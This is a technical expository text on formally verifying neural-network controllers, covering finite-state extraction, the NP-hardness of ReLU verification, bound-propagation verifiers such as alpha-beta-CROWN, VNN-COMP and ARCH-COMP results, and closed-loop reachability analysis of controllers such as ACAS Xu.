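A controller with memory receives an observation and chooses an action at each step, rather than accepting or rejecting its input. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract finite machines from such controllers without L*. They train a small autoencoder to reproduce the controller's memory vector after passing it through a narrow layer whose units can only be −1, 0 or 1. They then insert the autoencoder into the controller so that the memory passes through it at every step, and add another for the features the controller computes from its observations.

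The modified controller has finitely many memory states. Koul and colleagues run it and record in a table which state follows which under each observation. They then merge states that behave alike. When the bottlenecks distort the memory too much, they train the modified controller further to match the original's action probabilities.

They tried this on recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward, to play six Atari games. The ranges cover four bottleneck sizes:

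| Game | Score of the original network | Score of the extracted machine | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |

Some of the machines are small because the networks were doing something simple. The Freeway player always moves up, and the Bowling player ignores the screen and repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Watching the Bowling player would not easily have revealed this, so extraction is useful for understanding a controller even when proof isn't the goal. Merging can go too far for that purpose, because it can combine states with different meanings. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found this in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, and they start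 from the unmerged machine instead.

The Breakout result is the most instructive for verification because it involves a rare situation, where a safety property is most likely to fail. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network does this, but the extracted machine waits until the game times out. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores in Breakout and Space Invaders to such situations, which the bottlenecks reproduce poorly. A transition table built from recorded runs has the same weakness, since it has no entry for a combination that never occurred in those runs.

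If a well-trained agent's memory mirrored the states of its task, an extracted machine of the expected size could be trusted. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether it does, using tasks built on known automata. The agent chooses about half of the input letters, the rest are random, and the agent earns a reward if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The paper then checks whether a simple classifier can read the automaton's current state from the agent's network.

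Allchin looked in particular at permutation automata, in which no letter leads from two different states to the same one. One example counts b's modulo 4. For 86 of 103 such automata, the classifier could not recover the state well enough, although a network of the same design can track it when trained to do so directly. Most of the agents in these 86 cases also earned little reward, and few agents did well without tracking the state. Still, the size of the task's automaton does not reliably indicate what the agent's network contains.

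### Using the surrogate as the controller

Differences between the surrogate and the network don't matter for verification if the surrogate is deployed instead of the network. The engineer trains a network, extracts a finite-state controller from it, verifies that controller and discards the network. The proof then applies to the deployed controller without any equivalence test.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) takes this route. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, has finitely many states, and actions have random outcomes with known probabilities. The controller sees only an observation, which may be the same in several states, so it often needs memory. In one of the paper's small examples, three states produce the same observation. A controller with one memory state has to choose between up and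 down with the same probabilities each time, while a controller with two can alternate between up and down, which is enough to meet the specification.

Carr and colleagues train a recurrent network for the task and extract a controller from it using a bottleneck like that of Koul and colleagues. A bottleneck with B units allows at most 3ᴮ memory states. Combining the controller with the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, and a model checker computes the exact probability that this chain satisfies the specification, for instance that it reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9. If the probability is too low, they use the counterexample to find the critical decisions and measure how random the controller's choices are there. Based on this measure, they either allow more memory or train the network on new data from those situations, then extract and check again.

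*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents this loop as a way to close the gap between training a recurrent controller, which is efficient, and verifying one, which is generally hard. In the experiments, Carr and colleagues report results within 2% of the optimal benchmark values, so using a finite controller reduced performance very little there. Their method also scaled better than established POMDP solvers, by up to three orders of magnitude.

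Extraction can reduce performance much more in Atari games, where even the best extracted machines lost about 21% of the original score in Space Invaders and 45% in Breakout. Part of the difference may come from the method, because Carr and colleagues checked and repaired their controller, while Koul and colleagues only trained theirs to imitate the original. A model checker could have caught the missing press of the fire button, but only with a finite model of Breakout and a specification that covered the second board.

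To replace the network, the surrogate must also be able to process its inputs. In a POMDP, the observations are already a finite set. The machine extracted for Pong has three states and ten observation symbols, but a neural network still has to convert each screen image into one of those symbols. A proof about the three-state machine does not cover this image-processing network, and if the network picks the wrong symbol, the machine will take the wrong action even though it follows its verified rules.

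## Can a neural network be verified directly?

A verifier can work directly on the network's weights, which avoids having to transfer a proof from a surrogate. It must prove an open-loop property, meaning that every input in a given region leads to an output that meets a given condition.

The input region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the task as a single inequality:

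F(x) > 0 for all x in the box B.

F combines the network with the condition being checked. For example, if a controller must score "brake" above "accelerate", F(x) is the "brake" score minus the "accelerate" score. A counterexample is an input x in B for which F(x) is zero or negative.

### Straight pieces and how many there are

Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In most of the networks discussed here, it then applies ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so it is either on and outputs z, or off and outputs 0. For any fixed combination of on and off neurons, only weighted sums and constants remain, so the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. Each possible combination has its own flat-sided piece of the input space, which makes a ReLU network piecewise linear.

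Checking one piece is easy. Finding the smallest value of a linear function under linear constraints is a linear program, and standard solvers handle very large ones. The trouble is the number of pieces. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which for 300 neurons is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of them can never occur, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Consider

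t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. Each piece covers the full range from 0 to 1, so a second copy of t applied to the result rises and falls on each one, making four pieces. Twenty copies in a row have more than a million pieces but use only 40 neurons.

### What NP-completeness means here

In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a condition is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a linear program can quickly confirm a violation, given which neurons are on and off. It is NP-hard because it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "p or not q or r".

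VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of 3-SAT formulas that Edoardo Manino translated into networks. One such translation turns each variable into an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. For the clause above, the neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so when every input is 0 or 1, it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Fractional inputs such as ½ can make this output 1 even if the formula has no solution, so a second output adds up ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all variables, which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, which nobody knows how to do and most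 researchers consider impossible.

This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools correctly decided all 100 of Manino's formulas, which have up to 100 variables. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks to compute the same function with more neurons that can switch between on and off, which makes the same property harder to prove.

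A single input can show that a network violates a property, but proving that the network satisfies it means ruling out a violation on every piece, and nobody knows a way to keep all such proofs short.

### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The task is to prove that y ≤ 1. This is true, because y is the absolute value of x.

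Interval arithmetic isn't enough. Each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives the bound y ≤ 2. This calculation does not account for the fact that the first term reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

A linear bound keeps this information. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Using this for both neurons gives

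y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x's cancel, which completes the proof.

Splitting the input at 0 works too. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Practical verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting, and differ mainly in how they compute the bounds and in how and when they split.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programs

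Katz and colleagues published their hardness proof together with Reluplex, an algorithm that extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Reluplex gives each neuron a variable z for its sum and a variable a for its output. It first ignores the requirement that a = ReLU(z) and looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints and violate the specification. If there are none, the property holds, because leaving out a requirement can only add solutions. If there are some, Reluplex picks a neuron where a ≠ ReLU(z), corrects one of the two variables, and repairs the other constraints with further simplex steps. It delays splitting a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case until it has corrected that neuron repeatedly.

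In the two-neuron network, a violation might be y ≥ 1.1. The linear constraints allow x = 0 with both outputs equal to 1, which is wrong because ReLU(0) = 0. If corrections neither find a valid assignment nor rule one out, Reluplex splits on the first neuron. This gives two cases, y = x and y = −x, and y can't reach 1.1 in either.

Many of the same researchers continued this line of work with Marabou, published in 2019. NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, adds a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. For example, if no violation is possible when neuron 3 is on and neuron 17 is off, NeuralSAT records this combination and never explores it again, whether the other neurons are on or off.

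Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake instead described the network as a mixed-integer program in 2019, so that general-purpose optimisation software could do the splitting. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, their kind of encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and requires

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, and a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1 these constraints force a = z, and with d = 0 they force a = 0. The software usually starts by allowing d to take any value between 0 and 1. For l = −1 and u = 1, the last two constraints become a ≤ d and a ≤ z + 1 − d. Adding them gives a ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same line as in the hand calculation. The software fixes d to 0 or 1 only where this bound is too loose.

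### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Solving a linear program for every case takes too long on large networks. Bound propagation replaces each linear program with a direct calculation. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, is based on bound propagation.

The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line above or below it, depending on the sign of the neuron's weight and whether the verifier is computing an upper or lower bound. It then substitutes the previous layer's formula and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds F in the box. The signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the box gives its smallest value, so no search is necessary. If that value is positive, the property holds.

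The lines depend on the range of each neuron's sum z, which the verifier can find by running the same calculation with that neuron as the output. Li and colleagues compare the time one backward pass takes to the time it takes to compute a gradient in training. A graphics processor can run the calculation for tens of thousands of boxes at once.

The name of the tool refers to two sets of numbers that it tunes. α is the slope of the line below a ReLU. If z can be positive or negative, the best upper line is fixed, but αz is a valid lower line for any α between 0 and 1. The choice can matter a great deal. To bound y from below in the two-neuron network, the verifier uses

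y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, this gives only y ≥ −1. If the two slopes are equal, it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Large networks have thousands of slopes, and α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every choice gives a valid bound, so stopping the optimisation early can make the bound looser but never unsound.

When the bound is still too low, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the problem into subproblems, computes a bound for each, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest again. One way to split is to cut the box in half. The largest gap between ReLU and its upper line is ½ when z ranges from −1 to 1, and ¼ when it ranges from −½ to ½. The gap disappears once the range no longer crosses 0. Li and colleagues usually cut the input with the largest product of width and coefficient in the linear bound, because it has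 the most influence on the result.

Splitting input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Splitting each of five ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can handle. But halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small greyscale image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. For networks with that many inputs, verifiers split neurons into on and off cases instead, as Reluplex does.

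β makes use of what these neuron splits reveal. Suppose that a neuron computes z = x₁ + x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the verifier is examining the case in which it is on. Its output is then x₁ + x₂, for which the box alone gives a lower bound of −2. But in this case z can't be negative. The verifier may therefore subtract β·z from the bound for any β ≥ 0, since subtracting something non-negative from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it gets x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ + x₂) = 0, which is the correct minimum. The condition z ≥ 0 cuts the box diagonally, so the verifier could not have expressed it by shrinking the box. α,β-CROWN optimises β by gradient ascent as well.

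Once every undecided neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program can decide the case. The method is therefore complete in principle, but k undecided neurons can lead to 2ᵏ cases, so a run may reach its time limit and return "unknown". To avoid unnecessary splitting, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by starting from many inputs and moving each in the direction that lowers F. If it finds none, it computes a single bound for the whole box and splits only if that bound is inconclusive.

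Small improvements to this loop can save a lot of time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team describes a new step that removes parts of a subproblem where no violation is possible. The team says this step can cut running time by more than half on neural networks that serve as proofs of stability.

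### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft. Five outputs score the possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

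One of the ten properties is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if another aircraft is almost straight ahead and flying towards this one. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

VNN-COMP still uses these networks. It checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 cases. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved every case in 2026 within the 116-second limit. PyRAT took less than two seconds on most of them and about 25 seconds on the hardest. Graphics processors explain only part of this progress, because nnenum solved 183 cases without one.

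The tested property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Most of the failures break the rule that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A network that breaks this rule advises a needless turn, which is undesirable but does not mean a collision. Because all ten properties are open-loop, the 139 proofs do not show that two aircraft will stay apart.

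### What the best tools can prove

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, up from the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked the year before. Its main track had 3,373 cases in 24 benchmarks, and every team could choose among cloud machines of equal cost. In each benchmark, the tool with the most points scored 100 and the others scored in proportion, so a benchmark with 12 cases counted as much as one with 1,080. α,β-CROWN won the competition, as it had in 2025.

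| Place | Tool | Cases solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 (92.1%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 (79.4%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78.2%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 (59.0%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 (46.0%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

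Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the new Vibecheck tool in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the language model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines most of the techniques described above and had no incorrect results.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of this gap comes from benchmarks on which it produced no results, but the pattern also fits the fact that violations are often easy to find, while most of the effort in a modern verifier goes into proving that there are none.

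The winner's 93.8% is not the chance that a new network can be verified, because teams supply settings for their own tools and many also propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, though it had removed many easy cases from some of those seven, which made them harder for every tool.

α,β-CROWN left 209 cases unsolved, and 190 of them come from just five image-classification benchmarks. One of these benchmarks uses networks that Konstantin Kaulen had trained specifically to be robust. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, and about 5% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the wider networks the figure was 14%. He then selected 60 cases across the range of difficulty, of which α,β-CROWN solved 38 in the competition.

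The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each of its 18 properties requires the classification to stay the same under small changes to a particular image. Some allow changes to only one pixel, others to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. Yet it proved only 123 of 200 similar properties for two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, although here too the team had removed the easy cases. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The size of the input region, the number of neurons that can switch within it and the kinds of operation the network uses also matter. A proof about one image covers only that image and the permitted changes to it.

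The results for the transformers also show how hard it is to check the verifiers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and a false proof would probably go unnoticed on this one. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which a search found a counterexample, so few or no counterexamples may remain to contradict ACT.

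The organisers rerun reported counterexamples, with separate rules for violations small enough to be rounding errors, but have no comparable check for proofs. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples many inputs and may report "proved" if the sampled outputs stay within the allowed range. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, but SobolBox still received full marks on two benchmarks. Tools can also lose points for invalid counterexamples, and a bug that produced them caused at least part of Agate's large penalty. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check.

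### Benchmarks from control

Five benchmarks in the main track have some connection with control:

| Benchmark | What a proof establishes | Cases | True / false | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | Advisory scores obey a rule in a region of encounters | 186 | 139 / 47 | 3 |
| linearizenn | An aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a simpler linear model | 60 | 59 / 1 | 9 |
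| cersyve | A safety certificate is valid throughout a bounded state space | 12 | 6 / 6 | 3 |
| lsnc_relu | A stability certificate is valid in part of the state space | 80 | 68 / 12 | 2 |
| tllverifybench | A random network's output stays on one side of a random number | 32 | 20 / 12 | 5 |

The last benchmark, tllverifybench, is not really a control problem. Its networks have a special structure, called a two-level lattice, for which fast dedicated algorithms exist, and James Ferlez proposed it to compare those algorithms with general verifiers. Some networks have as many as 67 million parameters, but most of these are zero, and there are only two inputs. In the rows for tllverifybench and linearizenn, the tools that solved every case include SobolBox, which did not provide sound proofs.

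cersyve and lsnc_relu are more relevant, because they include the plant. A certificate function assigns a number to each state of the system, and if it passes certain checks at every state, it proves safety or stability for all time. The checks compare the certificate's value now with its value one step later, so they involve the controller, the plant and the certificate together. Both benchmarks combine all three into one network, and an ordinary open-loop verifier can then check the condition.

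The input region in cersyve is the entire bounded state space instead of a small box around one example. This is feasible because the systems have only two to six state variables and the combined networks only a few thousand parameters. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 cases, and half of the proposed certificates were invalid.

lsnc_relu concerns a drone with four rotors that moves in a vertical plane, and was much harder for most tools. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 cases, but no other tool proved a single one. To keep the problem within the reach of ReLU verifiers, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. The 68 proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves exactly as this network predicts. Extending them to the original equations would require a bound on the error of the approximation.

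## Can a controller and its plant be verified together over a fixed time?

To prove that the cruise controller keeps its distance for 5 seconds, a verifier has to track the network and both cars through 50 decisions from every permitted starting state. Reachability analysis does this by computing with sets of states instead of single runs.

### One control period at a time

The reachable set at a given time contains every state in which the closed loop can be at that moment. Li and colleagues describe exact computation as generally intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers, so tools compute an over-approximation, or enclosure, instead. The tools proceed as follows:

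1. Enclose the initial states, usually in a box.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over this set, for instance by bound propagation.
3. Push the set through the plant's equations for one control period, allowing for every command within the bounds.
4. Check whether the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set at any time during the period.
5. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the new starting set, and return to step 2 until the time is up.

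If no enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the specification holds. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove this by induction. The first enclosure contains all initial states, and if an enclosure contains every state the loop can be in at one step, the next enclosure contains every state it can be in at the following step. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the verdict is "unknown", and refuting the specification requires an actual run that reaches the unsafe set.

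Step 3 must account for the plant's continuous motion between decisions. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) divide each control period into short steps and enclose the motion throughout each step. Their tool starts with a candidate polynomial for the motion, with an error band around it, and inserts both into the equations of motion. If the result lies inside the original band, the band contains the true motion. Otherwise, the tool widens the band and repeats the check.

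### Why errors build up

In a simple example, the plant's state is a single number x that follows the rule x' = x + u, where x' is the state one control period later. If the controller computes u = −0.5x, then x' = 0.5x and the state halves at every step. From the starting set [−1, 1], the true set of states after ten steps is about [−0.001, 0.001].

Now suppose the verifier stores x and u as separate intervals. At the first step, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so x + u lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. This calculation includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller never outputs 0.5 when x is 1. The enclosure grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step and reaches about ±58 after ten. These sets are all sound, but they make a very stable system look unstable.

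Boxes cause a second error, called the wrapping effect, that doesn't depend on the controller. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step. After one step, the smallest box that contains a rotated square is about 1.41 times as wide as the square, and this box is the starting set for the next step. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

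Splitting the initial set reduces both errors. In the one-dimensional example, propagating 100 pieces of [−1, 1] separately gives a combined enclosure of about ±0.58 after ten steps, a hundred times narrower than before. But the number of boxes multiplies with each additional variable, as it does when splitting a network's inputs.

### Keeping track of what depends on what

A better remedy is to write x and u in terms of the same unknown. If x = α, where α is any number between −1 and 1, then the controller's output is −0.5α, so x + u = 0.5α and the enclosure halves exactly as the true set does.

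A set in this form is a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. Rotating a zonotope rotates its vectors and gives another zonotope, so this form also represents the rotating square exactly.

A trained network will only come close to −0.5x. Suppose bound propagation shows that

−0.5x − 0.01 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.01.

These symbolic linear bounds are formulas in x, so they preserve the connection between state and command. The verifier can represent the command as u = −0.5α + 0.01β, where the new unknown β is the network's deviation. After ten steps, the enclosure is about ±0.021, because each step adds an error of 0.01 but the closed loop halves all the earlier errors.

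Every step also adds an unknown, so the zonotope would eventually become too large to handle. Tools therefore occasionally merge the smaller terms into a box, which loses some of the preserved dependence.

Most plants also have nonlinear equations. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the unknowns, such as α₁α₂ or α². A Taylor model is a polynomial, typically in the initial state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the example, the state after one step would be 0.5x + [−0.01, 0.01]. Both can handle additions and multiplications accurately, but they must replace functions such as sine or the sigmoid with a polynomial and an error bound.

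The dependence can still be lost at the interface between the controller and the plant. Shen and Chou point out that earlier combinations of Taylor models and network bounds typically converted the state to plain intervals before bounding the network. Their tool, DiffReach, avoids this conversion by requiring the network's upper and lower linear bounds to have the same slope. Such a pair is already a Taylor model with a linear polynomial, so the plant calculation can use it directly.

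The choice of polynomial also matters, because a Taylor polynomial is very accurate near one point but can be useless across a wide set. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], Xie and Alanwar found that a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 was 30 million times wider than the true range. The Taylor series at 0 diverges when |x| > 0.2, even though the function is smooth. A Chebyshev polynomial fitted to the whole interval gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

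In a closed loop with a similar term, the Taylor enclosure blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev version proved the specification. Interval arithmetic proved none of the six cases in this comparison, although simulations suggested that all six were safe. Chebyshev polynomials usually had a much smaller advantage than in that closed loop. At degree 4, they allowed an initial set only 5% wider for a cruise controller, and 25% to 67% wider for another benchmark with neural controllers. These proofs cover a discrete-time version of the plant, and extending them to continuous motion requires two further error bounds.

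### What the tools proved in 2026

The closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues report is a good measure of what these methods can do. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same machine. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models for the plant with linear bounds for the network, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. Its results are not directly comparable with the others because it lets the controller react continuously instead of at fixed times.

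The networks are small. None has more than about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, far less than the largest networks in the open-loop competition. The table gives some of the results for the three tools that use sampled controllers:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | Refuted, 6.8 s | Refuted, 6.1 s | Refuted, 1.9 s |
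| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | Unknown | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | Proved, 2.3 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 7.6 s |

The cruise-control result is a proof about infinitely many starting states, but the task is easier than it sounds. According to the benchmark's equations, a car that ignored the lead car and held its speed would have a gap of about 67 after 5 seconds, even from the worst starting state, while the rule requires about 52. The same car would break the rule about 1.6 seconds after the proof's time limit. The proof therefore mainly shows that the network does not make the car speed up at the wrong moment.

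JuliaReach needed only one run to find a violation for the airplane. The run started from the highest permitted value of every state variable, and the violation occurred within seven control periods. JuliaReach computed a rigorous enclosure around this run, so numerical error cannot explain the violation.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had used the same 12 benchmarks the year before, with the same four tools and a fifth, NNV. The verdicts of the tools used in both years hardly changed. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its proof for the double pendulum went from 40 minutes to 14.

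### Climbing and descending

VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above another aircraft and is descending. The two must be more than 100 feet apart vertically at the end of each of the next ten seconds.

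An advisory allows the pilot several accelerations. The tools simplified this by always taking either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

| Initial rate of descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Refuted |
| 25.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |
| 28.5 ft/s | Refuted | Refuted |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same result on all eight cases, and JuliaReach matched them on the four it was run on. No case took more than half a second. The plant is simple because time advances in whole seconds and the acceleration is fixed for each second.

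The refutations are less alarming than they look, because the aircraft start 25 seconds apart horizontally and are not yet close to each other during the ten seconds that count. At 28.5 ft/s, no controller could satisfy the rule, because even if the pilot immediately pulled up at the strongest acceleration any advisory allows, the vertical distance would be at most 97.5 feet after two seconds.

### Where the enclosures become too large

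The quadrotor is a drone with 12 state variables. Within a 5-second horizon, it has to reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there. Each of the six variables for its initial position and velocity can vary by 0.4 in either direction. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove it only for variations of 0.004, which is a hundredth of the required range in each variable and a trillionth of the volume.

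The order reverses on the double pendulum, where CORA could not settle a case that both other tools proved. An "unknown" verdict may therefore depend more on how well the tool suits the problem than on the controller.

No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark as originally posed. Its speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. The plant's equations are linear, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear specification. There is also very little room for error, since at the closest and fastest permitted start the speed is about 0.396 and the limit about 0.403. In CORA's analysis, the enclosure of the reachable states grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, although ordinary simulations looked stable. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of initial velocities.

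In CartPole, the controller has to bring a pole balancing on a moving cart almost to rest within 8 seconds and keep it there for another 2. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to go through 500 decisions, each of which can add to the error. CORA proved the specification in 227 seconds, but only after shrinking the initial range of every variable to 40%, which left less than 3% of the initial set's volume. No other tool proved even a reduced version.

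Research tools can handle more variables than the competition requires. Shen and Chou analysed a model of six connected quadrotors with 72 state variables over 100 steps in about 0.2 seconds. Their enclosures of the position variables were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region covered by 100,000 sampled runs. For a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables, the enclosure at the tip was almost twice as wide as the sampled region, and dividing the initial set into 512 parts removed only part of this excess. Over longer periods, some of their continuous-time enclosures became infinitely large. The difficulty thus depends on how strongly the variables affect each other and how long the analysis has to run, as well as on the number of variables.

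### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark tests whether the way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. Either of two networks of the same size can control it. One learned from individual states through ordinary reinforcement learning. The other learned from sets of nearby states, so that it would remain reliable when the state was slightly uncertain.

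Both controllers satisfy the specification, but CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one and 412 seconds to verify the standard one, for which it had to keep splitting the initial set. CROWN-Reach used 25 boxes for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller, and immrax reported a proof only for that one. Robust training probably makes verification easier because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which keeps the enclosures small.

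This is only one pair of networks, but Shen and Chou found a similar effect with a more direct method. They add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = prediction or tracking error + λ · log(1 + V).

V is the sum of the enclosure's widths over all variables and time steps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The reachability tool is differentiable, so it can calculate how a small change to each network parameter would change V. Gradient descent can therefore reduce V along with the error. In tests with 1,000 random initial sets, the networks trained this way had much smaller enclosures and performed only slightly worse.

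An engineer who can still retrain the controller therefore doesn't have to wait for a better verifier. However, when the plant is a learned network, as in some of these experiments, the proof applies only to the learned plant.

### Working backwards from a collision

The open-loop proofs for ACAS Xu in the previous section concern single advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the system keeps two aircraft apart. They assumed conditions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

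Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. Each combination of grid cell and previous advisory then has one fixed command, which a computer can find by running the network once. The method needs no bounds on the network's outputs, so it works for any size or type of network.

It then works backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Bak and Tran divided all such situations into 1,267,200 regions. For each region and command, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued that command. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a path from a permitted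 start to a near-collision.

The networks' command is constant within each cell, and with a fixed command the aircraft's equations are linear, so the set of earlier states can be computed exactly. Errors therefore do not build up as they do with boxes.

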